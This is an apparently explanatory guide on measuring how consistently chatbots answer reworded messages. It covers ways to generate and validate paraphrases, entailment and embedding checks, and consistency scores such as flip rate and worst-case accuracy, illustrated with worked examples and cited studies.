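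Tone and formality depend on too many features of a sentence for rules to handle, so testers usually ask a language model to write the whole variant. Chataigner and colleagues, who call their version of this method AUGMENT, asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and DeepSeek-V3.1 for five kinds of variant: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive, formal style, and African American English. Each request included examples and prohibitions, such as not changing any other words when replacing prepositions. The models could return up to five versions of each sentence, with the best first.

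Annotators then judged whether 4,452 of these variants followed the instruction, kept the meaning, and were sentences a real user might plausibly write. Even strong models often failed at narrow tasks such as switching between active and passive, where only about 33 percent of ChatGPT's variants and 39 percent of DeepSeek's passed. With synonyms, 62 percent of DeepSeek's variants passed, and because it offered several per sentence, 98 percent of the sentences got at least one valid variant. It is therefore worth requesting several candidates and discarding most of them.

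The instruction also affects which variants a model writes. When Chataigner and colleagues simply asked for paraphrases, the models mostly produced formal rewrites and synonyms, and very rarely changed only the prepositions. The software that sorted these paraphrases made many mistakes, so the proportions are rough. Still, a tester who asks for "ten paraphrases" will probably get the kinds of rewrites the model tends to produce, which may look little like the messages people type on their phones.

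Real users' messages avoid that problem, but privacy rules make them hard to obtain. They are also hard to match, because two people rarely ask the same question with the same details. One compromise is to present a situation to volunteers and have each write to the chatbot in their own words. A photograph, for example of a tub of leftover rice, would work better than a written description, since volunteers tend to copy the words they have just read. Some will still add details, such as how long the rice stood on the counter, and testers would have to remove those messages or treat them as different questions.

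A mixture of methods is practical for most tests. Testers can collect a small set of real messages to learn which kinds of variation occur and how strong they are, then use a language model to write many variants of those kinds and have people check a sample.

### One kind of change at a time

If a variant is more casual than the base message, half as long and full of typing errors, any of these three differences could have caused a changed answer. Xie and colleagues created this problem by requiring every variant to differ noticeably from the original in at least two respects, such as structure, tone or length. Their data can show that an instruction is fragile, but not which property of the wording caused the change.

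Mixing different kinds of variant also hides opposite effects. Chataigner and colleagues tested nine models on MMLU and on BBQ, a set of questions that measures reliance on social stereotypes. For Llama 3 8B on BBQ, accuracy averaged over all five kinds of variant was only 0.12 percent below the original, but formal style raised it by 1.92 percent and synonyms lowered it by 1.6 percent.

Those are relative changes. The model answered 41 percent of the original questions correctly, so each amounts to less than one percentage point. Their example of synonyms improving Falcon 7B Instruct's MMLU score by 6 percent is also weaker than it looks, because that model originally scored 24.9 percent, and guessing among four options would give 25.

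The results for Gemma 3 12B, the strongest model the researchers tested, are better evidence. When they switched sentences between active and passive, the model's BBQ accuracy fell by 7.34 percent on questions about disability and rose by 3.1 percent on questions about sexual orientation. With uncontrolled paraphrases, it fell by 3.49 percent on the disability questions and rose by 0.22 percent on the sexual orientation questions.

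Even here, the cause is uncertain, because the automatic filter that chose the variants for this test worked badly on active and passive sentences. By the annotators' judgements, only 43 percent of the variants it accepted were valid, barely more than the rewriting models managed without a filter. In the faulty ones, the models had often added synonyms, deleted content or rearranged the sentence without switching the voice. Any of these changes may have lowered Gemma's accuracy on the disability questions. Testers who ask for one kind of change therefore have to check that they got it.

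They should also record how large each change is. The base message "How long does cooked rice keep in the refrigerator?" has nine words. The variant with "last" and "fridge" changes two of them, or 22 percent. The variant with "cookd" and "refrigirator" also changes two, but by only one letter each. Neither the number of changed words nor the number of changed letters is the true size of the edit, so it makes sense to record both, along with the ratio of the two messages' lengths.

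Without such records, a comparison between two sets of variants can mislead. In the African American English variants, DeepSeek changed 22 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words) and ChatGPT changed 5 percent. Larger edits generally change more answers, so a chatbot would probably look more sensitive to the dialect in DeepSeek's version than in ChatGPT's, even if it treated the dialect features the same way in both.

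### Four ways to check the meaning

Researchers judge the other methods against human annotation, but annotators don't always agree. Chataigner and colleagues had two annotators judge each variant and a third break ties. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa for formal style was 0.79 on ChatGPT's variants and 0.75 on DeepSeek's, but for synonyms it was only 0.23 and 0.16.

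Most of the disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural, and two of the three annotators were not native speakers of English. Testers can reduce the problem by asking about naturalness and meaning separately. For meaning, they can ask whether a correct answer to either message would also be a correct answer to the other. Specialised topics need annotators with relevant expertise. None of the three annotators had expertise in African American English, so their judgements of the dialect variants carry less weight.

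A judge model can do the same work faster and more cheaply. Its instructions should state exactly what has to stay the same. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) used two judge models, which were instructed to reject any rewording of a medical exam question that changed the diagnosis, medication, symptoms, findings or overall context of the case. Context included the severity and timing of symptoms, the side of the body, and any negation. Asking only whether two texts are similar would probably let more of these errors through.

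The third method, embedding similarity, is the easiest to automate. An embedding model turns the original message and each variant into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Testers then calculate the cosine similarity between each variant's vector and the original's, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. They keep every variant that scores above a set threshold.

Embedding models learn these numbers largely from the contexts in which words occur, so words with different meanings can get similar numbers. "China" and "Guangzhou" do because they appear in the same news reports and travel guides, although one is a country and the other is a city in it. Negation can also be missed. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as very similar, since they share a topic and most of their words. A high score is evidence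 that two messages are about the same thing, but they may still say opposite things about it.

In their study of five rewriting strategies, Xie and colleagues measured how far each strategy moved an instruction in embedding space. Noise moved it the furthest, by about 0.36 on average, and ambiguity the least, by about 0.07. A tester who kept only the closest variants would therefore discard harmless misspellings but keep hedges that make the task less specific.

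Entailment gives a stricter check. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "He lives in Guangzhou" entails "He lives in China", but not the reverse, because he could live in Beijing. Two statements have the same literal meaning when each entails the other. Natural language inference models are language models trained to estimate the probability that one text entails another.

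Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, combine the two directions by multiplying the probabilities:

*S(v, v′) = P(v entails v′) × P(v′ entails v)*.

Suppose a model gives "He lives in Guangzhou" a 0.98 probability of entailing "He lives in China" and gives the reverse 0.05. The score is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. An average would be 0.515, which could look like a borderline case, but the product is close to zero because one direction fails. By contrast, "Cooked rice keeps for four days in the refrigerator" and "Cooked rice lasts four days in the fridge", with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95, score 0.92. Li and colleagues accept a change at 0.8 or above, so both probabilities must be at least 0.8.

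They compared this score with cosine similarity on thousands of possible word substitutions. They sorted the pairs into four groups, according to whether each measure was above or below 0.8. These are the averages for each group, with one example from it:

| Example from the group | Average cosine similarity | Average entailment score | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States → USA | 0.94 | 0.97 | Both |
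| Cambodia → Kampuchea | 0.75 | 0.94 | Entailment only |
| China → Guangzhou | 0.88 | 0.08 | Cosine similarity only |
| Yugoslavia → Germany | 0.69 | 0.00 | Neither |

Li and colleagues then used each measure as the filter in the same test, which searched for substitutions that would make a model fail. The edited texts had an average entailment score of 0.33 with the cosine similarity filter and 0.98 with the entailment filter. This comparison is partly circular, because the entailment filter selects for high entailment scores. A judge model's ratings are better evidence, and they were 3.42 out of 5 with the cosine filter and 4.60 with the entailment filter. However, the judge belonged to the same Qwen2.5 family as the model that had proposed the substitutions, so a judge from another family would have been more convincing.

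The models under test withstood 69 percent of the attempts to make them fail when the substitutions had passed the entailment check, but only 51 percent when they had passed the cosine check. Some of the extra failures were probably correct responses to a changed meaning, so a loose check can make a model look more fragile than it is.

Alkaeed and colleagues instead required a probability of at least 0.85 in each direction and a low probability of contradiction, and at least two of three inference models had to agree. This rule and Li and colleagues' product rule can give different results in borderline cases. Two probabilities of 0.86 meet the 0.85 minimum, but their product is 0.74, which is too low for the product rule. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.81 just pass the product rule, with a product of 0.80, but fail the other rule because 0.81 is below 0.85.

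Strictly speaking, a question can't entail anything, because it is neither true nor false, so testers can turn the request into a statement, such as "The user wants to know how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator". The problem is smaller for medical exam questions, which consist mostly of statements about a patient. Testers should check the whole message rather than single words, because "hot" and "spicy" mean the same in a sentence about curry but not in one about bathwater. Li and colleagues add that inference models are less reliable with rare names, specialist vocabulary and long texts.

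The four methods work best in sequence, starting with the cheapest. Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write ten variants of each of 200 medical questions, in styles ranging from expanded abbreviations to plain language for patients. Of these 2,000 variants, 1,776 passed the entailment check. The judge models rejected 23 of those. A clinician spent three weeks reviewing all 1,776 and restored eight of the 23, which left a final set of 1,761.

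The clinician approved 99 percent of the variants that passed the entailment check, which is reassuring, but did not review the 224 that failed. If inference models handle specialist vocabulary poorly, the check may have rejected many sound translations between medical and everyday language. The remaining variants would then be milder than the full set, and the chatbots would look more robust than they are. A clinician's review of even 50 rejected variants would have shown whether this had happened.

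### Nine styles at ELOQUENT 2025

An experiment at the University of Amsterdam shows what can go wrong when the meaning check is weak. It was part of the 2025 edition of the shared task whose 2024 prompts included the football question. The new test set, described in *Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task* (Karlgren, Engels and colleagues, 2025), dealt mainly with values and habits. One item is the question of whether it is more important to be polite or honest, and another comes from a medical student who would rather study art.

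Sotic and Kamps (2025) report in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track* that they rewrote 15 of the English prompts by hand in nine styles each, which gave 135 variants. They used GPT-4.1 to rate how closely each variant matched the base message in meaning and intent, on a scale from 0 to 5. The same model answered each message in a separate session, then rated how closely each response matched the response to the base message, again from 0 to 5.

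| Style of the variant | Similarity of the variant to the base message | Similarity of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 5.00 | 3.39 |
| Quick, intuitive thinking | 4.94 | 3.11 |
| Polite | 4.89 | 3.50 |
| Different formatting | 4.89 | 3.44 |
| Conversational | 4.83 | 3.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.78 | 3.50 |
| Assigned persona | 4.78 | 3.67 |
| Slow, deliberate thinking | 4.33 | 3.56 |
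| Technical jargon | 4.28 | 3.11 |

The count of 15 prompts is probably a mistake. An average of 15 whole-number ratings can be 4.27 or 4.33 but not 4.28, whereas all nine averages in the first column are possible with the 18 items in the organisers' list. If Sotic and Kamps did use all 18, two of them were strings of invented words, and it is unclear what "the same meaning" would be for those.

In the table, messages with nearly identical meanings got answers that only partly overlapped. The aggressive variants had a perfect score for meaning, but their responses averaged only 3.39. The change in style may not explain this, because Sotic and Kamps do not report a control in which they sent the base message twice and compared the two responses. Most of the questions have no single right answer, so two replies to exactly the same words might also have scored between 3 and 4. The order of the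 styles is also uncertain, because there were so few prompts and ratings varied by about one point within most styles. Chance could account for most of the differences between rows.

Sotic and Kamps also closely read the responses to one question, in which the model had to rank six values, including individual freedom, safety and equality. The base message got one ranking with a reason for each place. The aggressive variant got a different order and no reasons. The polite variant got a discussion of several possible priorities instead of a single list, and the conversational one got several example rankings. The responses to the persona and step-by-step variants stayed closest to the original order. Because this is one question with one response per style, it illustrates how answers can differ but doesn't show how politeness or aggression usually affects them.

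Four of the nine styles are instructions about the task or the chatbot's role, so they are not styles in the sense used here. "Think step by step" tells the chatbot to write out its reasoning. If someone asks which of two phone plans is cheaper, "the second one" correctly answers the plain question but is incomplete if the message also asks for the steps. Requests for quick or careful thought are also directions about how to do the task. An assigned persona, such as "You are a lawyer", goes further by giving the chatbot a role, and a lawyer's reply to a question about a rental contract should differ from a friend's. Karlgren and colleagues list the persona variants under the label "expert", which describes more than a tone of voice.

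Such instructions can change performance a great deal. A request to think step by step, for example, cut GPT-4o's accuracy gap on dialect by more than half. But a chatbot has not failed a robustness test if its answer changes because it followed a new instruction. In the Amsterdam data, the mean similarity was 3.37 for responses to the five remaining styles and 3.46 for responses to the four instructions. The averages are close, but only the first is evidence about robustness to wording. A tester can treat a message as containing a new instruction if the added words describe the answer the user wants or how the chatbot should produce it.

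GPT-4.1 did not make this distinction when it checked the variants. It scored the requests for quick thinking 4.94 out of 5, higher than the polite variants. This may be partly because it was instructed to judge only meaning and intent, not what a good answer would have to contain.

Using one model for all three jobs makes errors of this kind hard to detect. If GPT-4.1 misreads jargon, it may approve a faulty variant, answer the wrong question, and then rely on the same misunderstanding when it compares the responses. Sotic and Kamps warn that some of the middling scores may reflect the model's uncertainty instead of real differences between the responses. A better design uses separate models to write the variants, check them, answer them and grade the answers, and has people review a sample at each stage. Chataigner and colleagues did part of this by not testing the two models that wrote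 their variants.

### When "maybe" is information

Some small words that seem stylistic are part of a message's content. Suppose a patient writes, "I took two tablets this morning," and the reworded version is, "I think I took two tablets this morning." A chatbot can work from a known dose after the first message, but after the second it should probably suggest counting the remaining tablets before the patient takes any more. A tester who treats the two messages as equivalent will count that careful answer as an inconsistency.

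The reverse error, removing uncertainty, is easier to overlook. When asked to make a message more formal or concise, a language model may cut words that seem to add nothing. "I think I might be allergic to penicillin" may then become "I am allergic to penicillin", which states a suspicion as a fact. To prevent both errors, Alkaeed and colleagues instructed the rewriting model not to add or remove facts or introduce uncertainty, and the judge models to reject any variant that changed the level of certainty. If the rewriting model could not make a change safely, it had to leave the question as it was and flag that it had done so.

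Variants can generally add or drop a hedge on the request, as in "Could you maybe tell me how long cooked rice keeps?", because it only changes the tone. But a hedge on a fact shows how sure the user is, so every variant of "I think the rice is from Tuesday" has to keep the "I think".

Translation between everyday and medical language needs similar care, because the everyday word is often broader. A patient who reports feeling "dizzy" may feel light-headed, unsteady, or as if the room is spinning. "Vertigo" means only the last of these and suggests different causes. Checking entailment in both directions should catch the change, since vertigo implies dizziness but dizziness does not imply vertigo. This depends on how well the inference model handles medical vocabulary, so checking these variants is a good use of a clinician's time.

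## Scoring consistency

Once the variants have passed their checks, testers send them to the chatbot and turn its answers into scores. These scores depend heavily on the formula used. In the example below, the same chatbot scores 75 percent by one formula and 25 percent by another.

### Six scores for the same twenty answers

Suppose a chatbot gives these answers to four questions in five wordings each (wrong answers are in italics):

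| Question | Neutral (base message) | Casual | Formal | Misspelled | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How long does cooked rice keep in the refrigerator? | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| 2. How many legs does a lobster have? | 10 | 10 | 10 | *8* | 10 |
| 3. What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | *Sydney* | Canberra | *Sydney* | Canberra |
| 4. Which planet is the hottest? | *Mercury* | *Mercury* | *Mercury* | *Mercury* | *Mercury* |

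N is the number of questions, and k is the number of wordings per question, counting the base message as wording 1. For question i in wording j, c(i, j) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and d(i, j) is 1 if the answer differs from the answer to the base message and 0 otherwise. A(j) is the accuracy on wording j across all questions, and n(i) is the number of wordings for which the chatbot gave its most common answer to question i.

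| Score | Formula | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | Σᵢ c(i, 1) / N | 3/4 = 75% | How often the chatbot is right in the original wording |
| Average accuracy | Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j) / (N × k) | 12/20 = 60% | How often it is right if users pick a wording at random |
| Worst-case score | Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j) / N | 1/4 = 25% | How many questions it gets right in every wording tested |
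| Spread | maxⱼ A(j) − minⱼ A(j) | 75% − 25% = 50 points | How far accuracy differs between the best and the worst wording |
| Flip rate | Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j) / (N × (k − 1)) | 3/16 = 19% | How often a rewording changes the answer |
| Agreement with the most common answer | Σᵢ n(i) / (N × k) | 17/20 = 0.85 | How uniform the answers to each question are |

Base accuracy, the usual benchmark score, gives the first three questions the same score, although the chatbot gets the Australia question wrong in two of five wordings. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), models answered 2,365 science questions in 32 configurations, which differed in wording, order of answer options and number of worked examples. Results from a single configuration were a poor guide to which questions are hard for a model. Their reliability, which would be 1 for a perfect measure, was at most 0.65 for any model. Averaging over all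 32 configurations gave a reliability of at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

Accuracy averaged over all the wordings can stay the same even when individual grades change, because gains and losses can cancel out. Faghih and colleagues measured these changes with a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the base message's grade differs from the most common grade across the wordings. On TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, the small model Qwen3 1.7B was right on 16.9 percent of questions by either grade, but the two grades differed on 23 percent.

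Not all of those mismatches were switches between right and wrong, because responses could also be graded "not attempted." On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the same model had a mismatch rate of 22 percent but answered only about 1 percent of questions correctly, so nearly all of its mismatches must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. Such a switch matters to users, because "I don't know" is much better than a confident error, but it does not mean the model lost knowledge.

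The mismatch rate also leaves out cases where a minority of wordings get a different answer. In the worked example it is zero, because the base message always gets the most common answer.

Testers can interpret the spread only if each column contains one kind of change. The spread is large here because misspelling caused errors on two questions. If the chatbot had instead got the Australia question wrong in the casual and formal wordings, the spread would have been 25 points and the other five scores would have stayed the same. If a program writes five paraphrases of each question, the third paraphrase of one question has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of another, so the spread between columns means little.

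The flip rate does not measure whether a change improved the answer, and it depends on which wording is used as the base. The same twenty answers give a flip rate of 7/16, or 44 percent, instead of 19 percent when the misspelled wording is the base. Faghih and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where the base answer is right and the most common result is wrong, or the reverse, so comparing figures requires checking the definition first.

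Agreement with the most common answer does not depend on the choice of base, but it also does not reflect how the remaining answers differ from each other. The Australia question scores 0.6 whether the two wrong answers are both "Sydney" or one is "Melbourne". To capture this difference, Faghih and colleagues also calculate the chance that two randomly drawn wordings get different results, which is 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of wordings that got each answer. This gives 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48 when both wrong answers are "Sydney" and 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56 when one is "Melbourne".

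The worst-case score is the strictest, because it gives the lobster question, which the chatbot got right four times out of five, the same mark as the planet question, which it never got right. The best-case score is the share of questions that the chatbot gets right in at least one wording, which is 75 percent here. Faghih and colleagues interpret the best-case score as an estimate of the knowledge a model contains but cannot always retrieve. They argue that open questions can't be answered correctly by chance. That is less convincing when a question has only a few plausible answers. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will be right at least once in five tries 97 percent of the time.

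### Consistent and wrong

The chatbot always gets the planet question wrong, but the question improves both consistency scores because it has perfect agreement and no flips. Suppose an update teaches the chatbot to answer "Venus" to the formal and casual wordings. Average accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent, but agreement falls from 0.85 to 0.75 and the flip rate rises from 3/16 to 5/16. A tester who looked only at consistency would conclude that the update had made the chatbot worse.

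Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, put about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in six wordings, to 34 models. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (−0.51).

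Lunardi and colleagues could not fully explain why the models whose answers changed least were wrong so often, but the paper's accuracy figures suggest a simple reason. The six weakest models had almost identical scores on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22 and 27 percent. This would happen if they all chose the same option number for every question. Their answers would then be perfectly consistent but show no knowledge of the subject.

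The result also depends on whether testers compare the answers themselves or only their grades. If the chatbot had named five different wrong planets, all five answers would be graded "incorrect", and the grades would agree perfectly. Agreement between the answers on that question would be 0.2, which would lower the overall figure from 0.85 to 0.65.

Some published scores compare only grades. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a test that asks for a fact on its own and again as part of a longer request. Its alignment score counts two wrong answers as aligned even if they contradict each other. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model's accuracy depends on the form of the request, but it does not measure whether the model gives the same answer both times. For mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues compared both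 grades and actual values, and found variation in the values that did not show up in the grades.

### The number of wordings must be fixed

Each added wording gives the chatbot another chance to fail, so the worst-case score can only fall or stay the same. The model does not have to change for this to happen. Suppose the tester in the example had used only s of the five wordings, chosen at random for each question. If the chatbot gets m of the k wordings right, the chance that all s chosen ones are right is

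C(m, s) / C(k, s),

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from m. For the lobster question with two wordings, this is C(4, 2) / C(5, 2) = 6/10. The average over the four questions is the expected worst-case score:

| Wordings per question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected worst-case score | 60% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 30% | 25% |

A worst-case score can only fall or stay the same as wordings are added, so it can't be interpreted unless the tester states how many it covers. Two chatbots' scores are comparable only if the tester used the same number of wordings for both, and preferably the same wordings. Adversarial tests are different because the tester deliberately searches for damaging wordings, which lowers the score faster.

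Lunardi and colleagues observed the same effect. As they added paraphrases, the share of questions to which a model gave a single answer fell steadily, to about 70 to 85 percent for the average model with six wordings. Adding a wording can never reduce the number of different answers, so this share could not have risen. They concluded that paraphrasing causes "increasing confusion" in the models, but the models saw each wording separately. They also took the steady decline as a sign that the paraphrases were good, although faulty paraphrases would also have produced a decline, probably a steeper one.

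Agreement with the most common answer also depends on the number of wordings. It cannot be lower than 0.5 with two wordings, but it can be as low as 0.1 with ten. The best-case score and the spread tend to rise as wordings are added. Average accuracy and the flip rate do not systematically change with the number of wordings, if the added wordings are of the same kind as the others.

Meaning checks make this harder to control because they remove more variants from some questions than from others. On one set of mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues had an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question after their usual checks, but 4.4 when a second judge model also had to approve each one. A worst-case score from the stricter set would look better simply because the set is smaller. Testers can avoid this by choosing one value of s, leaving out questions with fewer than s wordings, and using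 the formula above for the rest.

### Sensitivity, consistency and semantic stability

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two scores for tasks in which a model sorts texts into classes. They wrote the instructions in 30 ways and left the text to be sorted unchanged. Let p(y | x) be the share of the 30 wordings for which the model puts text x into class y, and let C be the number of classes. The sensitivity of the model on that text is

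S(x) = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln C,

where the sum runs over the classes. This is a normalized entropy. It is 0 if the model always chooses the same class and 1 if its choices are spread evenly over all of them.

One of Errica and colleagues' tasks was to say what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a person, a place or a number. For a question about when the Hindenburg crashed, Llama 3 chose the correct class, "number", under only 17 of the 30 wordings, and its sensitivity was 0.67. Errica and colleagues then added a sentence to the instructions saying that dates count as numbers. With this addition, the model chose correctly under 29 of the 30 wordings, and its sensitivity fell to −(29/30 × ln 29/30 + 1/30 × ln 1/30) / ln 6 = 0.08.

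Testers can calculate sensitivity without an answer key, so it is an easy way to find messages that need a closer look. When a chatbot's answers vary a lot on one message, testers should check whether the message itself is ambiguous, because the model may not be at fault. In the Hindenburg example, people might reasonably disagree about whether a date is a number, and the original instructions did not settle the matter.

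Sensitivity values are comparable only between tasks with the same number of classes. When a model's answers split three to two, sensitivity is 0.97 with two classes and 0.38 with six. An open question has no fixed number of possible answers, so Faghih and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases rather than the number of classes.

Errica and colleagues call their other score consistency, but they mean something different from agreement among variants of one message. They compare two different texts, x and x′, that belong to the same class:

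C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|.

The consistency of two questions is 1 minus the total variation distance between their label distributions, which Dwork and colleagues also use to compare distributions of outcomes. Suppose the model labels one date question "number" under 80 percent of the wordings and "description" under the rest, and gives another date question each label half the time. The two questions differ by 0.3 on each label, so their consistency is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7.

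Errica and colleagues suggest that high consistency points to a problem with the instructions, because the rewordings cause similar mistakes across the whole class. Low consistency suggests that the classifier itself is erratic. But the formula compares only the overall share of each answer. If the model gets one question wrong under the first 15 wordings and another wrong in the same way under the last 15, their consistency is a perfect 1, although no wording caused both errors. To find out which wordings cause errors, a tester has to look at the individual answers.

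A model that guesses at random would also score close to 1 on consistency and sensitivity. A model that always names the same class gets ideal values on both, so neither score can replace accuracy. On a test of whether a speaker is committed to a statement, Llama 3 and Mixtral had similar sensitivities (0.014 and 0.017) when the prompt included one example per class, but their F1 scores, which are close to plain accuracy in this setting, were 0.94 and 0.65.

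Flouro and Chadwick introduced semantic stability in *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (January 2026). It is a new name for agreement with the most common answer. They generate k paraphrases of a prompt and have the model answer each one, picking the most likely next word at every step to remove sampling noise. They call the share of responses that match the most common one PC@k, for paraphrase consistency, and semantic stability is the average PC@k over all prompts. In the worked example, semantic stability is 0.85 when the base message is counted as one of the five wordings.

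Flouro and Chadwick used the score to test their method for shrinking language models on Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. When asked for the largest planet in ten different wordings, the full model gave varied answers, including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and its PC@10 was 0.2. The shrunken model answered "the sun" six times, which raised the score to 0.6. They warn against trying to improve semantic stability without also checking accuracy.

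The paper's definition doesn't specify when two responses count as the same. The paper reports that the full model "scatters across answer formats" on arithmetic problems, so some of the apparent instability may come from correct answers written in different ways. For short answers, testers can solve this by converting "0.25" and "1/4" to the same form before comparing them, but longer answers need another approach.

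### Comparing free-text answers

The oldest automatic methods count shared words. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon tool that adds typing errors to a prompt and measures how much an open-ended response changes. It uses the word error rate, which is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn the first text into the second, divided by the length of the first.

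Word error rate works badly for advice. Changing "Cooked rice keeps for four days" to "Cooked rice keeps for ten days" replaces one word in six, for an error rate of 17 percent. Changing the original sentence to "It lasts four days" gives 67 percent, although the advice is the same. Schwöbel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their scores for question answering. When the question is who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo, "the Emperor of Japan" counts as wrong if the answer key says "the Imperial Family".

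Embedding similarity copes better with synonyms, but it combines substance, tone and format in a single number. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to diagnose a lung disease and return the result under two fixed labels, "answer" and "explanation". With the original prompt, the response scored 0.97 on BERTScore, a similarity measure based on embeddings. When the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the model gave the same diagnosis under different labels, and the score fell to 0.75. When the sentence structure was changed, the model gave the wrong diagnosis and scored 0.67. The harmless change of labels lowered the score by 0.22, and the wrong diagnosis scored only 0.08 below that. Any threshold that rejected the wrong diagnosis with some margin would also reject many sound answers.

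*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores with human judgement on a larger scale. Three models answered 100 prompts ten times each, and 2,976 people rated how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Two embedding scores and two word-overlap scores correlated with the ratings at 0.71 to 0.75. The correlations were lower on real chat messages than on questions about a short story. For Llama 3.2, they were 0.60 to 0.70 on the chats and 0.84 to 0.91 on the stories. The answers averaged about 50 tokens, so the scores may do worse on longer, more typical chatbot replies.

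Word overlap did about as well as embeddings in that study, but much worse in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025), where three volunteers judged whether answers to paraphrased questions meant the same thing. The correlation with their judgments was 0.73 for an entailment model, 0.55 for a paraphrase detector, and 0.26 for a word-overlap score. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same message, which tend to reuse the same words. A wording test compares answers to different wordings of a message, and these may pick up the vocabulary of each version.

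In a graded comparison, a judge model reads both answers and gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a number for how well they match. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses a yes-or-no verdict on whether two answers convey the same core information, even if they differ in form. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a rating from 0 to 100 for how well an answer agrees with a reference answer, following earlier work that counted answers rated above 70 as correct.

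A yes-or-no verdict is easier to use than a rating, because testers can put it straight into the flip-rate formula. A rating of 70 could mean that the answers agree except for a missing tip, or that they agree on everything except the dose. The 0-to-5 scale that Sotic and Kamps used has the same problem. Judge models also make mistakes, and their verdicts can vary with the wording of their own instructions, as *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports.

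Judging answers in pairs does not always sort them into consistent groups. A judge may decide that "three to four days" matches both "three days" and "four to five days", but that "three days" does not match "four to five days". The most common answer then depends on which pairs the tester compares first. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing every answer with either the base answer or a fixed list of points.

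### Separating substance from tone and length

Extracting the key claims takes more work but shows what changed. A language model splits each answer into atomic claims, simple statements that each contain one fact. The instructions in *IUQ* (2026) ask for the smallest facts that can stand on their own, without repetition. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) recommends splitting the whole text at once instead of sentence by sentence. Splitting by sentence could turn "It should cool first" into a claim that leaves "it" unclear.

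Testers then look for each claim in the other answers. *DECK* (2026) defines the consistency of a claim as the share of responses that contain a matching or entailed claim. This definition was written for repeated answers to one prompt, but it works equally well for answers to variants. Suppose all five answers to the rice question give a time limit of four days, four of them advise cooling the rice quickly, and two say to reheat it until it steams. The claims score 1, 0.8 and 0.4, so the time limit is stable but the advice on reheating varies.

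Claims are still difficult to match when answers paraphrase or reorder them, which *DECK* lists as an open problem. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) pools the claims from all the answers and groups similar ones, on the assumption that claims in large groups are more likely to be true. But a claim can appear in every answer and still be false, as the planet question shows.

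Extraction removes most of the tone, because greetings and apologies are not claims about the subject, but it does not remove the effect of length. If a formal message gets an answer with nine claims and a casual message gets three of those nine, the answers share only a third of their claims, although the short one may contain everything the user needs. Testers can deal with this by listing the required points before they see any answers. For the rice question, the list might contain the time limit and the advice to cool the rice quickly. Testers then mark each point in each answer as present, missing or contradicted. Extra material, such as a paragraph on the history of refrigeration, does not change the score.

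Missing and contradicted points should stay separate in the results, because a user who isn't told to cool the rice may still do it out of habit, while a user who reads "ten days" has been misled. The judge also needs to look for added claims that would change what the user does. An answer could include both required points and then say that rice left out overnight is safe after reheating. The extracted claims have to keep any hedges on facts.

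Two answers agree in substance if each required point is marked the same way in both (present, missing or contradicted) and neither answer adds a claim that would lead the user to act differently. Testers can then calculate the flip rate and the agreement score as they would for one-word answers. For accuracy and the worst-case score, an answer counts as right if it contains every required point and no harmful error.

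Tone and length get their own scores. For length, testers can divide the word count of the answer to a variant by that of the base answer. For tone, a judge model can rate formality and friendliness, preferably in a separate request, so that a warm answer doesn't get credit for facts it lacks.

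## Ruling out sampling noise and grading errors

When a chatbot seems to answer a reworded message differently, the cause may be sampling noise or a grading error rather than the wording. The chatbot might also have changed its answer if the tester had sent the original message twice, or the grading software might have scored two matching answers as different. In some published tests, one of these problems accounts for most of the apparent sensitivity to wording.

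### Why identical messages get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *zᵢ*, and the software picks one at random with probability

*P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)*.

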